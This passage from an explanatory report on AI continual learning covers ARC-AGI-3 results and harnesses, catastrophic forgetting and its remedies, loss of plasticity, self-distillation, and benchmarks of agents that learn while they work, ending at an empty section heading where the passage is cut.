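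OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores. OpenAI then changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record grew too long, replaced older parts with a summary (compaction). On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but Chollet accepted the general point. He rules out harnesses built for the test but allows general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

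When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two setups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The new provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter.

The table combines these scores with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that year's competition. All the scores are for the semi-private games.

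| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores come from different harnesses. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with reasoning set to "none", well above its best score in the standard harness. But her headline goes too far, because the model also made a large difference. Sol had both main settings in OpenAI's own test and still scored only 38.3 percent on easier games. With the standard harness,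 the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months.

The dispute matters because these models' weights do not change during a game, so the models can learn the rules only from what the harness carries over from one move to the next. The standard harness resembles Patel's saxophone class, in which each beginner has only the previous one's written advice, but it is less restrictive.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But the adapter seems fairer for a comparison with human learning, because the people in San Francisco had no notepad but kept their memories from one move to the next. The adapter's benefit may not come only from keeping hidden reasoning, since a model with its reasoning set to "none" should have little to keep. Summarising earlier play instead of deleting it probably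 helps too.

Some harnesses give the model much more help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program's predictions against what has happened in the game, and use the program to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, by the researchers' own count. ARC Prize keeps such results off its official leaderboard because the people who design the harness contribute some of the intelligence. It found that one specially built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game but left it at 0 in another.

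### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and its reasoning at the highest setting, Astra scored 98.6 percent. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that machines would still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. It now thinks that leading models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

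The program in Dubey's experiment needed over a thousand times as many actions as people, while Astra needed half as many as people, although the games and the type of program were different. Some of Astra's lead may reflect how people play, because pressing a key to see what happens takes almost no effort and ARC Prize paid its testers $5 for each game they finished, with no bonus for finishing in few moves. The test also counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason at great length between moves without losing points. The score therefore measures sample efficiency but not compute efficiency.

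Astra's notes suggest that it used that reasoning to build a precise model of each game. It invented a shorthand for recording positions, rules and plans, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's location and state. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, called this impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of problems in open-ended work.

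Cheaper models still lack the ability. Inkling 2 Small, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles with worked examples, but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in October. Being able to find a rule in given examples doesn't seem to be enough to find one by experiment.

### What the runs cost

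ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the run that scored 99.9 percent, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The best run with the standard harness cost $26,098. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter cut total tokens by 49 percent and time by almost three quarters, so forgetting increased the computation needed as well as hurting performance.

For this comparison, ARC Prize puts the cost of human players at $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished. If people finish 42 percent of the private games they attempt, as they did with the public games, each finished game costs around $35. Astra was therefore about ten times as expensive, or somewhat less if people finish fewer of the private games.

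ARC Prize also estimated the cost of running the players' brains on mains electricity. At 20 watts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 90-minute session costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game. Astra's $342 is about 500,000 times as much. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's price helps pay for chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity, while the brain figure leaves out everything else needed to keep a person alive and willing to play.

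The price gives only a rough idea of the computation. If the whole $342 went on renting H100 chips at October's rate of $2.74 an hour, it would buy 125 hours, or about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 40 percent of the chips' official speed. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in ten minutes, about the time a person spends on one game. On those assumptions, Astra used 600 times as much computation as the person. OpenAI's profit margin would make the true ratio lower, and newer chips that do more arithmetic per dollar would make it higher.

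Programs with much smaller budgets can also score well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's public competition, which limits hardware and bans internet access. The entry ran a compressed open model on one graphics chip for nine hours and scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. At October's H100 price, nine hours on one chip would cost about $25. The program tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It didn't train any weights on the test games.

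Frieder's run shows that learning a small game needs little computation once a capable model exists. It isn't directly comparable with Astra, because he built the system for the competition and used different games. Part of the run used weights he had trained further beforehand. The competition's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent on the private games, according to Faisal, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

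### What the models already knew

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of the real world's complexity. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and most of the games take a person only a few minutes. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

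The comparison is also limited because the models had learned a great deal before they saw the games. In Dubey's experiment, people had years of experience and the algorithm had almost none, but in ARC-AGI-3 both sides have prior knowledge, and the models have trained on far more text than any person could read. The designers kept words and symbols out of the games so that knowing facts wouldn't help, but a model can still use general skills from its training, such as testing one guess at a time or writing a program to search for a route.

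Developers could also have trained their models on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a company could have a model generate millions of puzzles, solve them and train on the successful solutions. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier tests. When Google's Gemini 3 solved a puzzle from one of those tests, it used the right colour for each number, although the prompt hadn't named the test or explained the colours. To make such practice less useful, ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones, and it doesn't count scores on the public games as official.

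A contest that tested learning from the beginning would need a model with no more experience than a person. The BabyLM models come closer, but they can't reliably learn in context, so they would probably have to learn each game by changing their weights, as the Atari programs did.

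## Experiments on forgetting and on building up knowledge

DeepMind's 2015 program learned each Atari game from scratch. An ordinary network trained on one game after another usually loses most of its skill at the earlier games as it learns the later ones. People don't forget how to ride a bicycle when they take up tennis. To retain old skills in this way, a machine needs extra data, memory or computation.

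### How a shared weight causes forgetting

Suppose a tiny network predicts how many minutes late a bus will be. It adds a shared weight, which it uses every day, to a weight for the type of day. On school days the bus is 6 minutes late, and on Sundays it is 3 minutes early. All the weights start at 0. After each trip, training changes each weight the network used by one tenth of the error.

The network trains on school days first. Its first prediction is 6 minutes too low, so both weights rise by 0.6, and they keep rising until each is close to 3. Then it trains only on Sundays. The shared weight makes it predict that the bus will be 3 minutes late, but the bus is 3 minutes early, so training lowers the shared weight and the Sunday weight until they add up to −3.

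| Stage | Shared weight | School-day weight | Sunday weight | School-day prediction | Sunday prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After school days | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| After Sundays | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |

The network now predicts 3 minutes for school days, although the school-day weight hasn't changed. Training changed the shared weight to fit the Sunday data, which didn't show that school-day predictions depended on it too. The same network could fit both kinds of day, since weights of 1, 5 and −4 would make its predictions right every day.

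In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that this effect could be drastic. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they trained a network on 17 sums that involve adding 1, such as 9 + 1, until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums that involve adding 2. Within five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the old sums fell to 20 percent. After ten rounds it was 1 percent, and by the fifteenth it was zero.

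People usually forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, participants learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They gradually forgot the old pairs as they learned the new ones. But people can also forget suddenly. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that learning a second movement task erased what people had learned of the first under some conditions but not others.

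A network can also retain more than a failed test suggests. French describes networks that seemed to have forgotten everything but relearned the old material very quickly, so some of the knowledge must have survived in their weights. Later work has found that the damage is often greatest in a network's last layers, which turn the output of earlier layers into answers.

### How the brain may avoid it

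Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts recent memories but spares old ones. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explains this by proposing that the brain learns in two stages. The hippocampus stores an experience quickly, then reactivates it in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Each reactivation changes the cortex's connections only a little, and an old memory consists of many such changes. *Considerations arising from a complementary learning systems perspective on hippocampus and neocortex* (McClelland and Goddard) adds that the hippocampus mixes these replays with new experience. In the bus example, the network would rehearse old school days between Sundays.

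If this theory is right, the cortex may need many small steps to learn, much as an artificial network does. Rehearsing one event could supply many of those steps, so counting only the events people live through would understate how much practice the cortex gets. The rehearsal wouldn't add to the lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP, which already includes sleep.

Mixing old and new lessons also seems to help rats. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second delay no faster than they had first learned it, as if the 8-second lesson had erased it. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly. Rats have a hippocampus too, so having one evidently doesn't protect every memory.

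### What the remedies cost

Developers can copy the replay idea by storing old examples and mixing them into later training. If the bus network alternates between school days and Sundays after its first lesson, its weights settle at 1, 5 and −4. The computation can grow quickly, though. A learner that picks up 100 skills, and practises every earlier skill each time it adds one, needs 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 rounds of practice, compared with 100 without replay. Replaying a small sample of the old data takes less computation but protects less well against forgetting. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Static Models* that a developer may not be allowed to keep private data for replay.

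A second remedy needs no old data. In 2016, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change weights that matter to an earlier task. Training on a new task B then minimises

L = L_B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_B is the error on the new task, wᵢ is the current value of weight i, and wᵢ* is its value after the old task. Fᵢ measures how strongly the old answers depend on that weight, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Σ adds up the penalties for all the weights.

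In the bus network, F is 1 for the shared and school-day weights and 0 for the Sunday weight, which is not used on school days. Training can therefore lower the Sunday weight to −6 without penalty. The shared weight returns to 3, and both predictions are right. The method must store an old value and an importance score for every weight, but these take far less space than a large collection of old data. Its main weakness is that more weights become important with every task. Eventually, a penalty strong enough to prevent forgetting may also prevent learning.

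Finally, a developer can freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones. A popular way to do this is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. A network stores its weights in large grids, and LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, B and A, to each frozen grid W:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 weights, 0.4 percent as many. Removing B and A restores the original model exactly, so a developer can keep a separate set for each skill.

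LoRA saves a lot of memory but only about a third of the computation, because every example still has to pass through the whole network. Training takes about four operations per weight per token instead of six. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Dan Biderman and colleagues, reports that models trained with LoRA keep more of their earlier abilities but learn less new material than models trained by updating all the weights. Keeping each skill in its own set of weights also makes it harder for one skill to help with another, and such transfer is much of what makes human learning efficient.

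### Networks that gradually stop learning

Even a network that never forgot anything could become unable to learn anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested for it with ImageNet photographs from 1,000 categories. A network learned to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. For each pair, it went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and then had to classify 200 new ones. The pairs didn't get harder, so a falling score would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

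The best networks classified about 88 percent of the pictures correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler type that can only add up weighted inputs. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that accuracy fell from 89 to 77 percent.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 100 categories of pictures, adding five at a time. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. The earlier training helped until about 40 categories, then reduced accuracy. By the end, the experienced network was 5 percent less accurate than the new one. Forgetting couldn't explain this, because the experienced network had kept training on the old categories.

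A simulated ant-like robot failed more severely. It learned to walk by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse even though the floor never changed, and after 20 million steps it was failing at every attempt.

Dohare and colleagues found that many of the networks' units had stopped responding and others had become very similar to each other. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result, a little like a neuron. Training adjusts a unit according to its effect on the answer, so a unit that always outputs zero gets no adjustment and keeps outputting zero.

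Their remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces the least useful units. After each example, it updates a running score for each unit:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

The algorithm gives a low-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the unit doesn't affect the network's answers at first. It then doesn't replace the unit again for a set number of updates, to give it time to become useful. In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 steps.

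This eliminated the loss in the 100-category experiment. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also let the robot keep improving for all 50 million steps. The replacements and running scores need little extra arithmetic, so the networks in these experiments had needed a suitable algorithm rather than more computing power. Testing that algorithm took Dohare and colleagues a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as training one network, because they had to repeat long runs with many settings. They considered a similar study of large language models impossible at the time.

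### Whether larger models have solved the problem

Most of those networks were tiny by current standards. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field went wrong by training small networks on many tasks. Developers now train a language model in stages, first on web text, then on selected documents, then on demonstrations, and finally by reinforcement learning. If each stage erased what the model had learned in the previous one or left it unable to learn, he reasons, the result would be useless. He attributes the success of this staged training mainly to large networks and broad pretraining.

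The studies he relies on support this, within limits. Mirzadeh and colleagues found in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) that wider networks forget less, partly because the corrections for different tasks interfere less. Ramasesh and colleagues found in *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2022) that pretrained networks resist forgetting better as the network and its pretraining data grow. Both teams mostly tested image classifiers on a short series of tasks. In an older study, from 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington eliminated catastrophic forgetting by first training a network on random samples from the same subject. French explains that this works when the subject is regular enough for new examples to resemble the old ones, which may not be true of a completely new field.

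A language model's training also has only a few stages, and engineers choose them to fit together. Dohare and colleagues say that loss of plasticity may not appear over a small number of tasks but is often severe over many. The robot lost its ability to walk even though the floor never changed, which counts against a suggestion Lampinen mentions, that abrupt switches between tasks cause the loss. In one test with handwritten digits, Dohare and colleagues' larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, but even the largest lost some.

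Pretrained language models can lose plasticity too. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion weights, first on mathematics and then on checking claims that depend on several facts. Its accuracy on the second task dropped to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there, although the model could learn this task before the mathematics training. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights and may be much more robust, but this result makes it hard to believe that pretraining alone has solved the problem.

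Lampinen thinks the greatest remaining weakness is positive transfer, which means using what one has learned to learn the next thing faster. Language models have practised a huge number of tasks but can't necessarily learn a new field as efficiently or reliably as that experience would suggest. They often learn well in context, but there is no general method for carrying what they learn over to later work. He cautions that a model doesn't need this ability for every goal. It could still discover something in a new field, even if a mathematician might learn that field more efficiently.

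Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, agrees that forgetting isn't a fundamental barrier. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast with his former student Khurram Javed, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. His claim goes further than the published experiments, which mainly measured the ability to learn new tasks. The algorithm spares useful units from replacement, but ordinary training can still change their weights, so it wouldn't necessarily have preserved the school-day prediction.

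Sutton and Javed expect much less than Lampinen does from improving today's language models, which Sutton says represent about a quarter of intelligence. They founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from human data. They argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's understanding will always be approximate and need constant updating. For the same reason, they call training on artificially generated data "a big mistake".

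If they are right, elapsed time could be a bigger obstacle than computation, because a single agent can't gain experience of the real world faster than events happen. Their target is a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power a brain uses. On current hardware, storage alone would take 13 H100 chips at one byte per weight, and together they can draw about 9,000 watts.

### Whether a model can learn this by imitation

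Language models learn mostly by imitating human writing, and Byrnes argues that they can't acquire continual learning this way, even though the writing includes many examples of people learning. He imagines training a network to copy an Atari-playing program while that program improves from random play over a million steps, then freezing the copy's weights. To keep improving as the original would, the copy would have to compute, using only its temporary memory, how the original's weights would change over millions of training steps.

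An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would find and run the learning algorithm of whatever it imitates, but a real network can find only what its own fixed calculation can express. Byrnes therefore thinks a language model can imitate what someone knows today, or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the years of learning it takes a person to build up a field that is missing from the training data. He doesn't believe that any set of notes could replace the twenty years of learning that make a 15-year-old a world expert.

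One reader replied that an agent with a database can record new facts and use them indefinitely, and could fill the database with the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes answered that continual learning should also produce new ways of thinking. He predicts, but has not shown experimentally, that a frozen model given a textbook on a radically unfamiliar science in its input couldn't understand, criticise and extend it.

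Some experimental evidence counts against Byrnes's view. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues trained a network on records of other programs learning by reinforcement. The network then improved at new tasks with its weights frozen. Byrnes is reluctant to take that result at face value. The frozen models that mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games don't settle the question either, because he accepts that learning in context can imitate a small amount of training, and those games take a person only minutes.

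Another reader suggested letting a model learn something in context, training its weights on the result, and repeating the process. Byrnes considers this a different proposal, because the learning would come from the training program and not from imitation. He leaves open whether it would work, and says his argument doesn't rule out superintelligent systems built on language models. The argument's practical importance therefore depends on how well developers can move what a model learns in context into its weights.

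### Moving a lesson into the weights by self-distillation

The simplest method is to train the model to respond as it would with the lesson still in its context. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as teacher and student. The student writes an answer given only a question, while the teacher is also given an expert's answer. At each token of the student's answer, training compares the probabilities that the two assign to the possible next tokens, and adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

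The teacher can do much better than the student because it sees a demonstration. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights was right 42 percent of the time without a demonstration and 100 percent of the time with one. Because the student trains on text it wrote itself, its existing behaviour tends to change less than it would if it copied an expert's words.

To test whether the method could teach new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. The articles came to about 200,000 tokens, which a person could read in ten hours.

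| Method | Direct questions answered fully | Indirect questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Putting the right article in the input | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might be which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025. The model could answer it only by using what it had learned about particular disasters. Training on the articles alone was nearly useless, but self-distillation worked almost as well as giving the model the right article. When the researchers taught one model three skills in turn, self-distillation also preserved the earlier skills, while ordinary training on demonstrations didn't.

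Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary training on demonstrations and four times as long, because the student has to write its answers during training. It also needs a model that is already good at learning in context, so the BabyLM models would make poor teachers. It scored lower than ordinary training for a model with 3 billion weights, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion.

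Later experiments cast doubt on how well it prevents forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related method whose teacher sees feedback on the student's work. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Its score on competition mathematics rose from 33 to 56 percent after the first stage, but fell back to 34 percent by the end. Its tool-use score was 49 percent before any training and 10 percent at the end. In a version that rapidly updated the teacher, scores fell to near zero after the third stage.

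Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score less at first, to 45 percent, but left the model better than it began in every category. Wang and colleagues think the difference comes from how detailed the corrections are. Reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole answer, whereas self-distillation gives a target for every token, and those targets include the teacher's mistakes and verbal habits. If the student's weights also update the teacher, the two can reinforce each other's errors.

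The experiments also showed some positive transfer. Self-distillation on science alone raised the competition mathematics score to 56 percent, almost exactly as much as training on mathematics did. Part of both gains probably came from something general, such as a better way of laying out an answer.

Models trained with Shenfeld's own method can also forget. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), one such model got worse at medicine and science as it trained on medicine, pathology and science in turn. A variant that restricted which changes training could make to the weights built up skill in all three. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a proof that self-distillation preserves earlier correct answers, but its assumptions can't hold in all of these experiments.

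Replay remains a strong alternative when the old data is available. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) compares ways of restoring a model's lost skill at science questions. Self-distillation raised the model's score from 56.0 to 62.5 percent, and replay raised it to 66.2 percent. But replay left the model about two points worse at tool use than self-distillation did.

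### Dividing lessons between text and weights

A model may not need to put every lesson into its weights. At the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Tiwari and colleagues presented a method that treats written instructions as "fast weights", which can change immediately, alongside the model's ordinary, slow weights. Another language model uses the learner's attempts, including the errors, to propose better instructions. The program keeps up to eight sets of instructions that work well on different problems. It then trains the weights by reinforcement learning for six steps while the learner uses those instructions, and revises the instructions again.

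Turing saw that instructions can convey much more than reward and punishment. On a puzzle that the model almost never solved at first, reinforcement learning alone made hardly any progress for about 250 steps. The combined method began to improve after about 50 steps, because the written feedback identified where an attempt had gone wrong.

On three harder tasks, the combined method matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third to 70 percent as many steps. It also better preserved plasticity, the model's ability to keep learning. In one run, the model practised fact-checking, then predicting the output of computer programs, then physics, for 200 steps each. During the second stage, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 18.5 percent to a peak of 21.1 percent, while the combined method reached 39.8 percent.

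Revising the instructions required 18 to 48 percent more attempts per step, but the method needed fewer steps, so it matched reinforcement learning with 16 to 51 percent fewer attempts in total. On the program-prediction task, each step took twice as long, but the method needed only a third as many steps, so training finished in about two thirds of the time.

Much of what the model learned stayed in the instructions. On the fact-checking task, accuracy was 21.2 percent with the trained weights and the new instructions together, 11.6 percent with the trained weights alone, and 10.6 percent with the new instructions and the original model. Tiwari and colleagues also tried to train the effect of the instructions into the weights by distillation, but this worked less well than keeping the instructions alongside the trained weights. Their method therefore divides lessons between the weights and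 the instructions more than it makes them permanent in the weights.

### Memories that change at different speeds

An ordinary language model has working memory that changes with every token and weights that never change after release. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues, proposes filling the gap between them with several learning processes, each of which compresses what it receives into its own internal state. Some update often and follow the current text, while others update rarely and keep information for longer. This resembles Lampinen's idea that machines may need learning systems that overlap in time, as the brain's seem to.

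Behrouz and colleagues built a language model called Hope on this principle and reported improvements in in-context and continual learning. But a model that modifies itself as it reads can become unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies the idea to images, has to limit the size of each change so that disturbances don't grow.

The extra computation needed for learning depends on how much of the model learns. A model with fixed weights uses about two operations per weight to read a token, compared with six for a full training step. Computation would therefore roughly triple if every weight learned from everything the model read, and would increase less if only some weights did. At the rate of improvement in AI chips that Epoch AI reports, the same money would buy three times as much computation in under three years.

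## Benchmarks of agents that learn while they work

Most tests of AI agents can't show whether an agent learns from its work. A typical benchmark is a long list of unrelated questions, and the agent starts each one with no memory of the others. An agent that can already answer the questions scores well without learning anything during the test. Letting the agent remember earlier questions wouldn't change much, because solving a problem about triangles is little help in solving one about probability.

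*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) makes this point about AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, and also warns against relying on total scores. An agent that answers nine in ten questions correctly from start to finish has a higher total than one that improves from two in ten to seven, even though the first may have learned nothing and the second has clearly learned something.

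### A database that changes halfway

To measure learning, a benchmark needs problems that share something an agent can discover only by working on them. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains 301 such problems in six sequences, which cover software, databases, radio signals, disease, sales and poker. Two or three specialists reviewed each sequence to check that it was realistic and that remembering the early problems would help with the later ones.

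In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. Nobody tells it how the database is organised, and the researchers deliberately made this hard to work out. They shortened the column names, so that prices are under "prc", and stored the prices of electronics in cents but those of office products and musical instruments in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 queries before it answers each question. A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, so a correct answer after five queries scores 1 − 5/15 = 0.67. An agent that remembers how the database is organised should need fewer queries on later questions.

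After 20 questions the database changes, as a company's might when it moves to a new system. Updated electronics prices go into a new column, but the old column remains. A query that worked before the change can therefore run without an error and return an outdated price. The agent has to notice which of its lessons no longer apply and keep the rest.

Asawa and colleagues ran every agent both with its earlier experience and with its memory wiped before each problem. They then calculated

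gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 on the database questions with experience and 0.205 without. Its gain was (0.551 − 0.205)/(1 − 0.205) = 0.44, so it achieved 44 percent of the possible improvement. Without the division, an agent that started at 0.9 could gain at most 0.1.

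No learner can reach the maximum score, though. A score of 1 on the database questions means answering all 40, including the first, without looking anything up. In the poker sequence, the maximum is the winnings of a simulated expert who knows each opponent's strategy from the first hand. It's unclear how far below the maximum a perfect learner would score, because the researchers haven't published scores for people. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, says on its official page, *Continual Learning Bench*, that work on human scores for some of the tasks is under way.

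### A quarter of the room to improve

The best agent was Sonnet 4.6 with its full history (everything it had seen and done) kept in its input. It captured 25.4 percent of its room to improve, averaged over the six sequences. The gain, calculated from the researchers' totals, varies widely between sequences.

| Sequence | Problems | What the agent could discover | Gain of Sonnet 4.6 with full history |
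|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How fast demand grows for each type of product in each city | 71% |
| Querying a database | 40 | Where the data is and how it is stored | 25% |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fixing bugs | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are | 23% |
| Estimating patients' survival | 20 | Which traits predict survival across several studies | 7% |
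| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | 3% |

Leaving out the sales forecasts would reduce the average to 16 percent. The imaginary furniture company in that sequence deletes its sales records after a year, so an agent that had kept them could base its forecasts on several years of data from three shops instead of one year from one shop. This is useful, but it's closer to keeping good records than to working out how an opponent thinks from their bets.

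Asawa and colleagues also tested agents that manage their memories more actively. With the notepad, the model rewrites its notes at each turn and sees them at the next. Mem0 extracts facts from what happens and retrieves the ten most relevant for each new step. ACE revises a playbook of lessons after every problem. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps one conversation and summarises it when it grows too long. All four agents used GPT-5.4.

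| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Average gain | Cost of one run through all six sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is true of the notepad and ACE, which cost more than three times as much as full history for less than half the gain, but not clearly true of Mem0, which tied with full history here. Mem0 leads by 22.4 to 18.9 percent on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which gives slightly different figures, but both scores have error margins of six points or more, so the lead isn't reliable.

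The clear advantage of keeping the full history is that a model can search it for whatever the current question requires, as long as the history fits in the model's input. A system that condenses experience has to select what to keep before it sees the later questions, and it can't recover what it discards.

### When experience makes an agent worse

In the poker sequence, one opponent calls every bet. A player who noticed this would stop bluffing and bet heavily on good hands. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when its memory was wiped before each hand, but only 115 with a notepad. Five of the twelve systems did worse at poker with experience than without it, although some of those differences are small enough to be luck.

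The sales forecasts show in more detail how an agent can mislead itself. After each round, the agent received a single score for 75 forecasts. When one round scored 0.945, it decided that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and cut its forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years. That round scored 0.936. It then decided that it had predicted too few, and forecast 321 for the following year, rising to 580 four years later. The scores had barely changed, and the agent could not have learned anything definite about one bed frame from either of them. A sensible forecaster would have treated the two rounds as weak evidence and settled somewhere in between.

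Agents also ignored evidence they needed. In the medical sequence, the agent estimates survival for 36 groups of patients with a fictional disease, using a series of studies that each record different data. One agent had worked with data on family history and mental ability in earlier studies. The fifteenth study left those out, and the agent decided that the 28 groups defined by traits missing from that study belonged to another project. It gave all 28 the same survival rates and scored 0.005, when the best possible score averages 0.162.

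To separate these two weaknesses, Asawa and colleagues measured each system's gain on the first problem after a change, when only old lessons could help, and its gain afterwards. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing from old lessons, so nearly all of its improvement came from practice since the last change. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained the most from old lessons but adapted more slowly to what was new.

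Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) also found that memory can do harm. In *AGENTCL*, they tested memory systems on coding, research and reasoning, comparing ordinary sequences of tasks with controlled sequences designed to test whether experience can be reused. The ordinary sequences barely distinguished one memory design from another, which supports Asawa's complaint about chaining unrelated questions. On those sequences, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agents worse. As a diagnostic tool, they built a memory that stores past interactions, insights and skills separately and discards experiences that seem unreliable.

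### Facts that go out of date

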